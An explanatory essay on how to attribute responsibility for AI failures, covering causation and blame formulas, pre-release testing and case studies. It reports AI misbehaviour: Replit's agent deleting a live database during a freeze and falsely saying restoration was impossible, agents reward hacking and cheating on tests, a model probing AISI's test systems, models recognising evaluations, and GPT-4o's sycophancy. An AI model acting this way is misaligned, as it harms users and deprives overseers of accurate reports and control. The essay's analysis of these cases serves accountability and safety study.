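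Better records may also help, since Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, TraceElephant, in which access to complete execution records substantially improved attribution. For now, it seems sensible to use these tools to suggest where a human investigator should look first. If an expert needs only half an hour for a typical transcript, a company can afford to have someone read the full record of any serious failure.

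### Why the earliest error?

Even a method with perfect step accuracy would depend on the rule that the earliest decisive error is the right answer. In the case of the deleted test results, Agent A made the first mistake when it left out the word "temporary". Sub-agent B made another when it deleted a file that plainly contained test results. Correcting either mistake would have saved the file, but the rule selects only Agent A's.

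Other rules would be just as reasonable. An engineer designing a final safety check may care most about the last point at which an agent could have stopped the deletion. Someone else may want to find the worst mistake. Zhang and colleagues themselves say their experts chose the most severe mistakes, which need not be the earliest.

The definition also favours early steps when two agents make separate mistakes. Suppose one agent copies the wrong exchange rate at step 2, and another divides by the rate at step 6 when it should have multiplied. Either mistake alone would spoil the answer. An ordinary but-for test clears both agents, because correcting only one mistake still leaves the answer wrong. Under the definition by Zhang and colleagues, correcting step 2 also means making all later steps correct, so step 2 is decisive. Correcting step 6 leaves the wrong rate in place, so the agent that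 made the first mistake gets all the blame.

This is harmless if a developer only wants to know where to start debugging, but it matters more if the two agents came from different companies and the result determines which company pays.

Failure attribution is also limited to the agents' own actions. The transcript doesn't include the administrator who gave Agent A too powerful a key or the manager who decided that the bank didn't need a backup. Investigators who get the correct answer, "Agent A, step 2", therefore know which component to examine, but they still have to work out who built, configured and approved it, what those people knew, and how to divide responsibility among them.

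### The Replit deletion

A well-known failure from July 2025 shows how much can depend on these other facts. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems.

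When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced messages stating that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when database queries came back empty. These messages deserve at least as much caution as reasoning traces, because a language model wrote them after the event in reply to his questions, though many people read them as a confession. An investigator would need the command history and the database's own log to establish which commands the agent ran.

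The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that restoring an earlier one was impossible. AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), a copy of an article in The Register, quotes his post of 19 July, in which he reported that the restoration had worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later said that the company had backups and that users could restore a whole project with one click, according to The Stack.

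If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data and lost it permanently. He told Fortune that he now knew better and would have challenged the agent's account. With a list of available backups from the database rather than from the agent, he would not have had to guess whether the data could be recovered.

An automated search for the earliest decisive error would probably select the command that deleted the data, or perhaps an earlier misreading of the empty results. Replit's agent made both errors. For assigning responsibility, it matters more that an agent working on a development version of the app could delete data from the live one. Masad wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and Replit began to separate development and live databases automatically. It also started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking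 their code.

Like the analyst's limit to temporary files, the freeze seems to have been an instruction that no other part of the system enforced. On 20 July, Lemkin complained that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds.

Lemkin had some warning, since he had caught the agent inventing data and reports before the deletion, and he kept using it on a project with live data. But Replit decided what its agent could access and could have prevented such deletions for all its customers at once, so the company seems mostly responsible. It is harder to say which people at Replit were responsible. Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's messages, which cannot show who gave the agent access to live databases or whether anyone at the company had objected.

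## How can responsibility be divided once the causes are known?

An investigation often finds that several people contributed to a failure, and an employer, insurer or court may want to know how much responsibility each of them bears. Computer scientists have proposed formulas for calculating this, which, like the but-for test, are based on what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

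### Where the but-for test fails

Courts rely heavily on the but-for test, and the European Commission uses it too. It works well when every fault was necessary for the harm, but when either of two faults would have been enough, as with the hospital managers' two signatures, neither counts as a cause. One-sided votes create the same problem. Suppose a bank's five-person release board needs three votes to launch a chatbot and approves it 5 to 0. If any one member had voted no, the chatbot would still have gone live, so under this test nobody's vote caused the launch.

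The test also fails when one fault causes the harm before another can. Suppose two AI agents each send a command to delete the only copy of a file. Agent A's command arrives first and deletes it. Agent B's arrives a second later, after the file is gone. Without A's command, B's would have deleted the file, so under the test A's command doesn't count as a cause, even though it deleted the file.

### Actual causation

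The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined causation in a way that handles both cases. Halpern explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that the definition starts with a causal model, which is a list of variables and a set of equations for how each variable depends on others. For the release board, the variables are the five votes and the launch, and under the equation the launch happens if at least three votes are yes. Roughly, one event is a cause of another if both happened and the second would have depended on the first after some change to the other variables. A further condition rules out changes that would create a connection where none existed.

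If two of the five members had voted no, the result would have been 3 to 2, and each remaining yes vote would have been decisive. Every member's vote is therefore a cause of the launch.

For the deleted file, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that B's command deleted nothing. The file would then have survived without A's command, so A's command is a cause and B's is not. This works only if the model has separate variables for whether each command was sent and whether it deleted the file. In a cruder model with only the two commands and the loss, nothing distinguishes A from B, and both commands are causes. The server's timestamps justify using the finer model.

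Porter and colleagues prefer to test whether something was a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions, which usually gives the same answers. Halpern objects that nobody has properly defined "sufficient". If Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works, the poisoning and the drinking still look sufficient for her death. A causal model's equations have to specify whether the poison had time to act.

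### A score for each person

So far every cause counts equally. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern proposed measuring a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's action makes a difference to the outcome. Anyone whose action is not a cause scores 0.

In the 5 to 0 vote, two other members have to switch before any one member's vote is decisive, so *k* is 2 and each member scores 1/3. In a 4 to 1 vote, the four who voted yes score 1/2 each. In a 3 to 2 vote, the three who voted yes score 1 each, because any of them could have stopped the launch alone. Members who voted no score 0 in every case.

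Now suppose the bank replaces the board with three reviewers, any one of whom can block a release, and all three approve a faulty chatbot. Each reviewer could have stopped the release without anything else changing, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. The scores can add up to 3 because they measure how close each person came to deciding the outcome, not how large a share of responsibility each should bear. With ten such reviewers, each would still score 1, because adding reviewers doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility when each can prevent the harm alone.

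The formula gives a more exact answer than Thompson's to the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. The excuse lowers a board member's score from 1 to 1/3 but never to 0, and it does not lower the score of a reviewer with a veto.

American tort law is sometimes stricter. Chockler and Halpern quote a principle that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, a victim can also recover the whole sum from one wrongdoer if the other has no money, so a board member who scores 1/3 could not count on paying only a third of the damages.

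The score resembles people's judgments in some settings. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. A version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how people assigned responsibility better than a simple counterfactual test did, and better than a measure of how far each player's count was from the truth. The score fits judgments about AI less well. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) swapped the roles of a human and an AI system in stories about harm. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even when both performed the same action. They also saw the AI's developer as an important cause, which reduced the causal role they gave to the user but not to the AI. The formula makes no such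 distinction, and gives the developer and the user a score of 1 each if the harm needed both their mistakes.

### What each person knew

Because blame also depends on knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. It is the average of a person's degree of responsibility over all the situations the person considered possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, but none knows who. After the prisoner dies, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each thought all ten were equally likely to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

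Suppose one of the three reviewers thought there was a 10% chance that the chatbot would give self-employed customers harmful advice, and expected her two colleagues to approve it. Her approval scores 1 if the fault exists and 0 if it doesn't, because then there is no harm. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If a careful reader of the test report would have put the chance at 60%, her degree of blame is 0.6 relative to what she should have believed.

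The formula works with either set of beliefs, and Chockler and Halpern leave the choice to lawyers. They note that different legal theories have used what a person believed, should have believed, or believed afterwards.

Judging blame by people's actual beliefs has an awkward result when they rely on one another. If the reviewer was 90% sure that a colleague would catch any fault, her degree of blame drops to 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If all three reviewers thought this, each is barely to blame for a release that any of them could have stopped. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, found a similar problem in a related definition, which bases blame on how much a person believed he or she could change the chance of harm. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to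 overfish, so he does too, and the definition assigns him almost no blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern respond by first assessing the whole group. Its blame depends on how much its members could have reduced the risk by coordinating, and on how much of a burden that would have been. Fishermen deserve little blame if they share no language, but a good deal if they could easily have met and agreed on limits. The reviewers at a bank are closer to the second case, since they can talk to one another over lunch.

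### Splitting a total

Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result. One way to compute it is to add people to a group one at a time and note how much each raises the chance of harm. Each person's share is the average increase they cause over every possible order.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, work through a case with two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they collide. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib assume that any car not yet in the group does its best to avoid a crash, which gives these chances of a collision:

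- 0.12 if both brake
- 0.6 if only the second brakes
- 0.2 if only the first brakes
- 1 if neither brakes

The first car's failure to brake raises the chance by 0.48 if it is counted first (from 0.12 to 0.6) and by 0.8 if it is counted second (from 0.2 to 1), so its share is the average, 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided.

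The first car gets the larger share of responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work. That is fair if the second car was on a steeper patch of ice. But if the second car's owner had failed to replace worn tyres, that neglect would reduce the second car's share, unless the investigator added the choice of tyres to the model.

The table compares the two measures for the bank, using Mu and Najib's version of the Shapley value.

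| Decision to release | Degree of responsibility, each | Sum of degrees | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board votes 5 to 0 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 1/5 |
| Board votes 4 to 1 | 1/2 for the four | 2 | 1/4 for the four |
| Board votes 3 to 2 | 1 for the three | 3 | 1/3 for the three |
| Three reviewers with vetoes all approve | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Ten reviewers with vetoes all approve | 1 | 10 | 1/10 |

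An insurer dividing a £90,000 payment among three reviewers needs shares that add up to the total, and the Shapley value gives £30,000 each. The degree of responsibility seems better for judging whether a reviewer failed in her duty, because she ignored the same warning whether she had two colleagues or nine.

The Shapley value also takes more possibilities into account. It ranks a factor that matters in hundreds of combinations of four factors above one that matters in a single combination of three. Methods based on the smallest set of changes do the opposite, and *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) objects to them for this reason.

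The Shapley value is the only method of dividing blame whose shares add up to the whole loss, treat equal contributions equally and depend only on each agent's contributions. However, *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that it can give an agent more blame when that agent improves its performance while the others behave as before. The Banzhaf index, a related formula, can assign more blame in total than there was loss. The paper proposes a method that avoids both problems but leaves part of the loss unassigned.

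They also propose that gaps in what an investigator knows about people's behaviour should never increase anyone's blame. This is a good rule when an audit trail is incomplete, at least for employees, but it would be too generous to a company that had a duty to keep the missing records.

### Decisions that respond to one another

AI agents and their operators act repeatedly and react to what others have done, which makes their case more complicated than a board vote, where each member acts once. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) showed in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that both the but-for test and Halpern and Pearl's definition can give misleading results in such cases.

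In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine instead. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water. An engineer who protects a chatbot against malicious emails could likewise be unfairly counted as a cause of failure when an attacker notices and switches to web pages.

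Chockler and Halpern's score can also assign an agent less responsibility because it is persistent. Suppose an agent deletes a file and would have tried again a minute later if the file had still been there. Two of its actions would have to change to save the file, so it scores 1/2, while an agent that would have tried only once scores 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues corrected this by ignoring the extra changes to the agent's own later actions, which gives both agents a score of 1.

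The researchers then tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two players, using 50 games at each of five lengths. In half of the six-round games, Halpern and Pearl's definition wrongly treated at least two of one team's 12 moves as causes. When such errors were corrected, the largest total change in the players' responsibility scores ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. In one five-round game that ended in a draw, the team could have won in 19 different ways. Under the simplest formulas, the first player was more responsible for the draw, but as the formulas included more detail, most of the responsibility shifted to the second.

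It would be unwise to let one formula decide who loses a job, since the choice of formula can reverse the ranking of two players in a short card game. The game was also an easy case, because the researchers knew every player's strategy and every random event, and could search all the alternatives. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) offers a faster search, but an investigator still needs to know or estimate how people would have reacted.

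### Gaps that come from the decision rule

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use these ideas to examine how organisations make decisions before anything goes wrong. They hold a person responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever the others did. If nobody meets this condition, there is a responsibility gap, even if no AI system is involved. The 5 to 0 vote leaves such a gap, although Chockler and Halpern give each member a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

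Naumov and Tao describe a dean who avoids unpopular decisions by handing them to a committee of three, which decides by majority in a secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee either result alone, but the dean could have decided either way and is therefore responsible for whatever the committee does. Naumov and Tao prove that if everyone can see all earlier moves, a decision rule has no responsibility gaps exactly when every route to a decision passes through a point at which one person could have settled it either way. They call this an "elected dictatorship". When people lack information, a person is responsible only if they also knew how to prevent the outcome, and it is harder to specify exactly which rules have no gaps.

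A second paper by Naumov and Tao, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), studies the opposite problem, in which more than one person could have prevented the outcome and each can blame another. If a US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, either could have made it law. When people decide in turn and see all earlier moves, only an elected dictatorship can prevent this diffusion of responsibility. With just two people, one of them must hold all the power from the start.

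A responsibility gap can remain even when people decide in turn. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) give the example of US states where a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner. If both refuse, neither could have guaranteed a reprieve, whoever went first. They also prove that checking a decision rule for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard in general, even when each person acts only once and in a fixed order.

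A bank would have the same gap if withdrawing a faulty chatbot required the consent of both its safety team and its product manager. It could close the gap by letting either of them withdraw the chatbot alone. If neither did, both would be responsible. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion and usually regard it as a defect, but it is safer to have two parties who can each stop the harm. The bank should worry more about harm that neither can stop alone.

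### What the formulas need, and what a trail can supply

Once the causal model and scoring rule are fixed, the result is hard to dispute. The board member who voted no bears no responsibility, and a reviewer with a veto cannot shift responsibility to colleagues. The exact numbers are less reliable. Halpern calls 1/(*k* + 1) "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> as an alternative, which would give each member of the unanimous board 1/4 instead of 1/3.

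Most disputes are likely to be about what goes into the causal model. In one of Halpern's examples, two companies discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent into a river, where 14 are enough to cause injury. Whether the second company is a cause depends on what the first could have done. If the first could discharge only all 15 units or none, the second company's 13 units never make the difference, but if it could have discharged 4, those 13 units would have determined whether there was an injury. Similarly, investigators at the bank need to know whether the release software let staff choose any percentage of customers or only all or none.

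The model also has to include duties. If 100 doctors fail to treat a patient, the patient's illness depends on all of them equally, yet most people would hold only the assigned doctor responsible. Halpern gets this result by adding a ranking of what is normal, in which the assigned doctor treats the patient and the others do not. Halpern concedes that this gives the modeler a lot of freedom, since a suitable ranking can clear almost anyone of responsibility. The modeler has less freedom if the hospital recorded the assignment before the patient fell ill.

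An audit trail can supply some of these inputs.

| Input | What a good trail contains | What investigators must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what, and when | Votes, approvals, commands and their times | Unrecorded calls and conversations |
| How the actions produced the harm | The approval rule, and the versions and settings for a replay | Evidence from replays and experts |
| Live alternatives | Each person's permissions and the options the software offered | Pressure from managers or deadlines |
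| Who had which duty | Named owners, reviewers and waivers | Duties under law or professional standards |
| What each person knew | Test reports and warnings, with the names of those who received them | What they understood, and what they should have found out |

*AUDITA* (2026) proposes to build the causal model directly from certified messages between agents. The model includes a variable for every action that an agent or person had a duty to take but did not, such as a halt command that nobody sent. *AUDITA* then applies Chockler and Halpern's score and marks those who only passed on someone else's message. The system reruns the events to check each score before including it in the report.

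It may be possible to rerun software, but not a meeting. The score of 1/3 for each member of the unanimous board assumes that the other four would have voted as they did. If one member had read out the missing test results and objected, two colleagues might have changed their minds, and the chatbot would have stayed offline.

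## What do tests before release show about who was at fault?

Test results are useful evidence of fault because people record them before anyone knows what will go wrong. For example, when the bank's head of digital channels signed the waiver, the log already contained the chatbot's test score of 94%, meaning the chatbot had given unsuitable advice in about one test case in 17. If the bank had run no tests, investigators would have to ask what the manager could have known, which depends on what a careful bank would have tested and found.

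### Verification and validation

Verification and validation can point to different people. Suppose the bank wrote a specification requiring its filter to block any loan whose monthly payment is more than 35% of the customer's income in the latest month. If the filter lets through a loan with a payment of 40%, it fails verification, and investigators would start with the people who programmed and tested it.

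Now suppose the self-employed builder earned £1,500 in March and £6,000 in April, and the chatbot recommends a loan that costs £1,200 a month. The repayment is 20% of April's income, so the filter correctly lets the loan through, although the repayment would have been 80% of March's income. The filter meets its specification but doesn't do what the bank needs. Investigators would then look at whoever wrote the rule, or accepted it without asking how self-employed people earn their money.

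Verification requires a specification that defines the right result. A mortgage calculator has one, since a formula gives the correct payment for every loan, interest rate and term. Nobody can write such a formula for suitable advice in every conversation, which is largely why the bank used machine learning. The developer supplies examples, and the training software adjusts the model to fit them. In a situation unlike any of the examples, there may be no document that defines what the model should have done.

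Testers of ordinary software also assume that if one input works, similar ones probably will too. This is risky with a language model, which may answer a question well but answer a rewording of it badly.

### Substitutes for a specification

Developers partly make up for the missing specification with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also run scenario tests, which put a system in a particular situation and vary the details. For example, engineers might simulate a car hitting a pedestrian at different speeds and angles, and check whether the car then stays still. Such a test could have exposed the fault that made the Cruise car drag a woman along a San Francisco street.

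In adversarial tests, people or programs try to provoke failures. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public competitions of this kind. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models in November 2026, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. That figure is a poor guide to how often the models fail ordinary users, who are not trying to break them. But once a developer has seen an attack succeed, it can no longer claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

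A safety case is a written argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires one. The developer must state its safety claims, argue for them, attach the evidence and have an independent assessor check the result. After release, the developer must monitor whether the claims still hold. The standard sets no pass mark or required number of test miles.

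In a safety case for the mortgage chatbot, the bank might claim that customers rarely get unsuitable recommendations because the filter stops most of the model's mistakes. Someone would then have to show that the filter works in the cases where the model fails, which was doubtful for customers with irregular incomes. If that person only assumed it, the safety case would record the assumption and who made it.

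A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared and checked it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The document still helped to assign responsibility, because Haddon-Cave could compare it with the aircraft's actual hazards. He criticised named individuals at the Ministry of Defence and at the two companies involved.

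### How much do clean tests prove?

Suppose a developer runs *n* tests and finds no failures. If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. The table shows this bound applied to a system used a million times a day.

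| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But if the system failed 100 times a day, all 3,000 tests would pass about 74% of the time. A manager who releases a system after 3,000 clean tests therefore can't claim that the tests ruled out hundreds of failures a day. Whether the release was reasonable depends on how much harm a failure does, since a thousand clumsy sentences a day may be acceptable but a thousand wrong drug doses would not be.

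Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the trial's researchers looked for them. If the bank's graders notice only half of the bad answers, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Repetition also weakens the result, because 3,000 tests made from 30 customers' questions, each worded 100 ways, may provide little more evidence than 30 tests.

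The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes in a discussion of drug safety. If 60 of the 3,000 test customers are self-employed and none of the 60 gets bad advice, the upper bound for self-employed customers is 5%, not 0.1%. The bank had no upper bound for customers with irregular incomes because it tested none.

Developers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each question came to producing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. Suppose each of 1,000 questions has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer. A tester who asks each question once has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers, but users who ask 100,000 such questions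 would get about 100 harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each of 100 to 1,000 test questions, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest to predict the highest probability in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low in only 34% of cases. Such predictions are imprecise, but they could warn a manager that a failure nobody has seen in testing is likely after release. When these methods are available, not having seen the failure beforehand is a weaker excuse.

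### Do the tests resemble use?

These calculations assume that test questions resemble those people will ask after release. The bank's test questions did not, because its testers had taken them from old chats that included few self-employed people. Testing a million more questions from the same chats would have made the bank more confident, but it would have learned little about how the AI would answer the builder.

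In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to solve this problem by testing new models on real conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed and cut each one off after a message from the user. A new model wrote the next answer, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

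When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. On the categories where a comparison was possible, the method was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming no change from the previous model worked about as well overall.

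The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

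A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The model labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of traditional test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py" were obvious clues. On tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, the model reasoned about how it was being monitored in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. The simulated conversations came much closer to real use on both measures.

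Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently in tests, because their software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers had written the software to do this, so it was fairly easy to find who was at fault. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so investigators have to ask whether the developer checked for this and how the developer responded to the results.

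The bank couldn't rely on OpenAI's predictions, even if its chatbot used an OpenAI model, because Williams and colleagues left out business accounts and software that connects to the models directly. Their results mainly describe ordinary ChatGPT users. The bank could use the method on its own chats, but it would have to add self-employed customers. It would still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

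### What do benchmarks measure?

A model can do well on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports the claim people base on it.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used keywords, a language model and human reviewers to select those that introduced a suitable benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about the selected papers.

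| Feature of the benchmark or paper | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Convenience also influenced the choice of questions. Developers of 12.3% of the benchmarks used only data that was easy to get, and developers of another 27.0% used some. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. A bank that relied on such a score could find that its chatbot miscalculates real mortgage payments.

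Almost half of the definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness". A company that cites a harmlessness score in its defence may therefore have to justify the definition first. The experts' answers also involved some judgement, and agreement was only moderate when second reviewers checked 46 of the papers (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review covers papers up to 2024, so some newer benchmarks may be better.

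Responsibility depends partly on who chose the benchmark and for what purpose. The people who wrote a general test of reasoning never claimed that it would show whether a chatbot gives good mortgage advice. If a manager at a bank used it for that, the manager should be able to explain why.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in how people check its work instead of doing the task they intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan measures how often agents do it in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In results it published in late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable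 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Cheating can spread among agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated afterward.

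Suppose the bank asks an agent to repair its filter and gives it 40 test customers. The agent writes code that recognises those 40 customers and blocks only their unsuitable loans. The audit trail will correctly show that the new filter passed all 40 tests. A manager who approved the filter on that basis did not know about the cheating, but could have discovered it by having somebody read the code or by testing the filter on another 40 customers hidden from the agent. Gray Swan's figures make the manager's ignorance harder to excuse, especially if the manager chose a model that cheats in half of its runs. Anyone who told the agent that passing the visible tests was enough should also have to explain that instruction.

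Professional testers have the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, monitored its cybersecurity tests for cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one test, which was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems.

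Asking the models afterwards didn't reliably reveal the cheating, and their reasoning traces often didn't mention it. AISI's staff therefore review transcripts by hand before publishing scores. AISI worries that pressure to release models quickly will leave outside testers too little time for this. If a company gives testers two days for work that takes two weeks, it should share the blame for what they miss.

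### OpenAI's flattering update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 shows how people can misjudge a release even after many tests. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later traced the behaviour to a combination of training changes.

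OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the checks before release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add details in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Prepared tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
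| Trial with a small number of users | Users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the update despite the expert testers' doubts because users had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". On the day OpenAI published its review, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he thought the biggest mistake was giving more weight to automated tests and the user trial than to the experts (Willison, 2025). A larger trial would not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

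Accounts differ on what the experts said before release. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test report. This matters for blame because a manager who had read a warning about sycophancy knew more than one who had only heard that something felt off. Dated Slack messages and a list of who read them could show who had seen such a warning before release.

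Even if OpenAI's account is right, the company could have known about the problem. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. But OpenAI did not test GPT-4o for sycophancy as part of its release process. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

It is less clear which people were at fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but don't say who gave the final approval. In its review, OpenAI says only that "we" decided. An approval entry with a name and reasons would have answered the question, at least inside the company.

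By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored, and OpenAI kept it to avoid losing its gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but it could no longer say it didn't know of the risk. If the March version harmed someone in May, it would be easier to show that OpenAI knew than if the April update had harmed someone on its first day.

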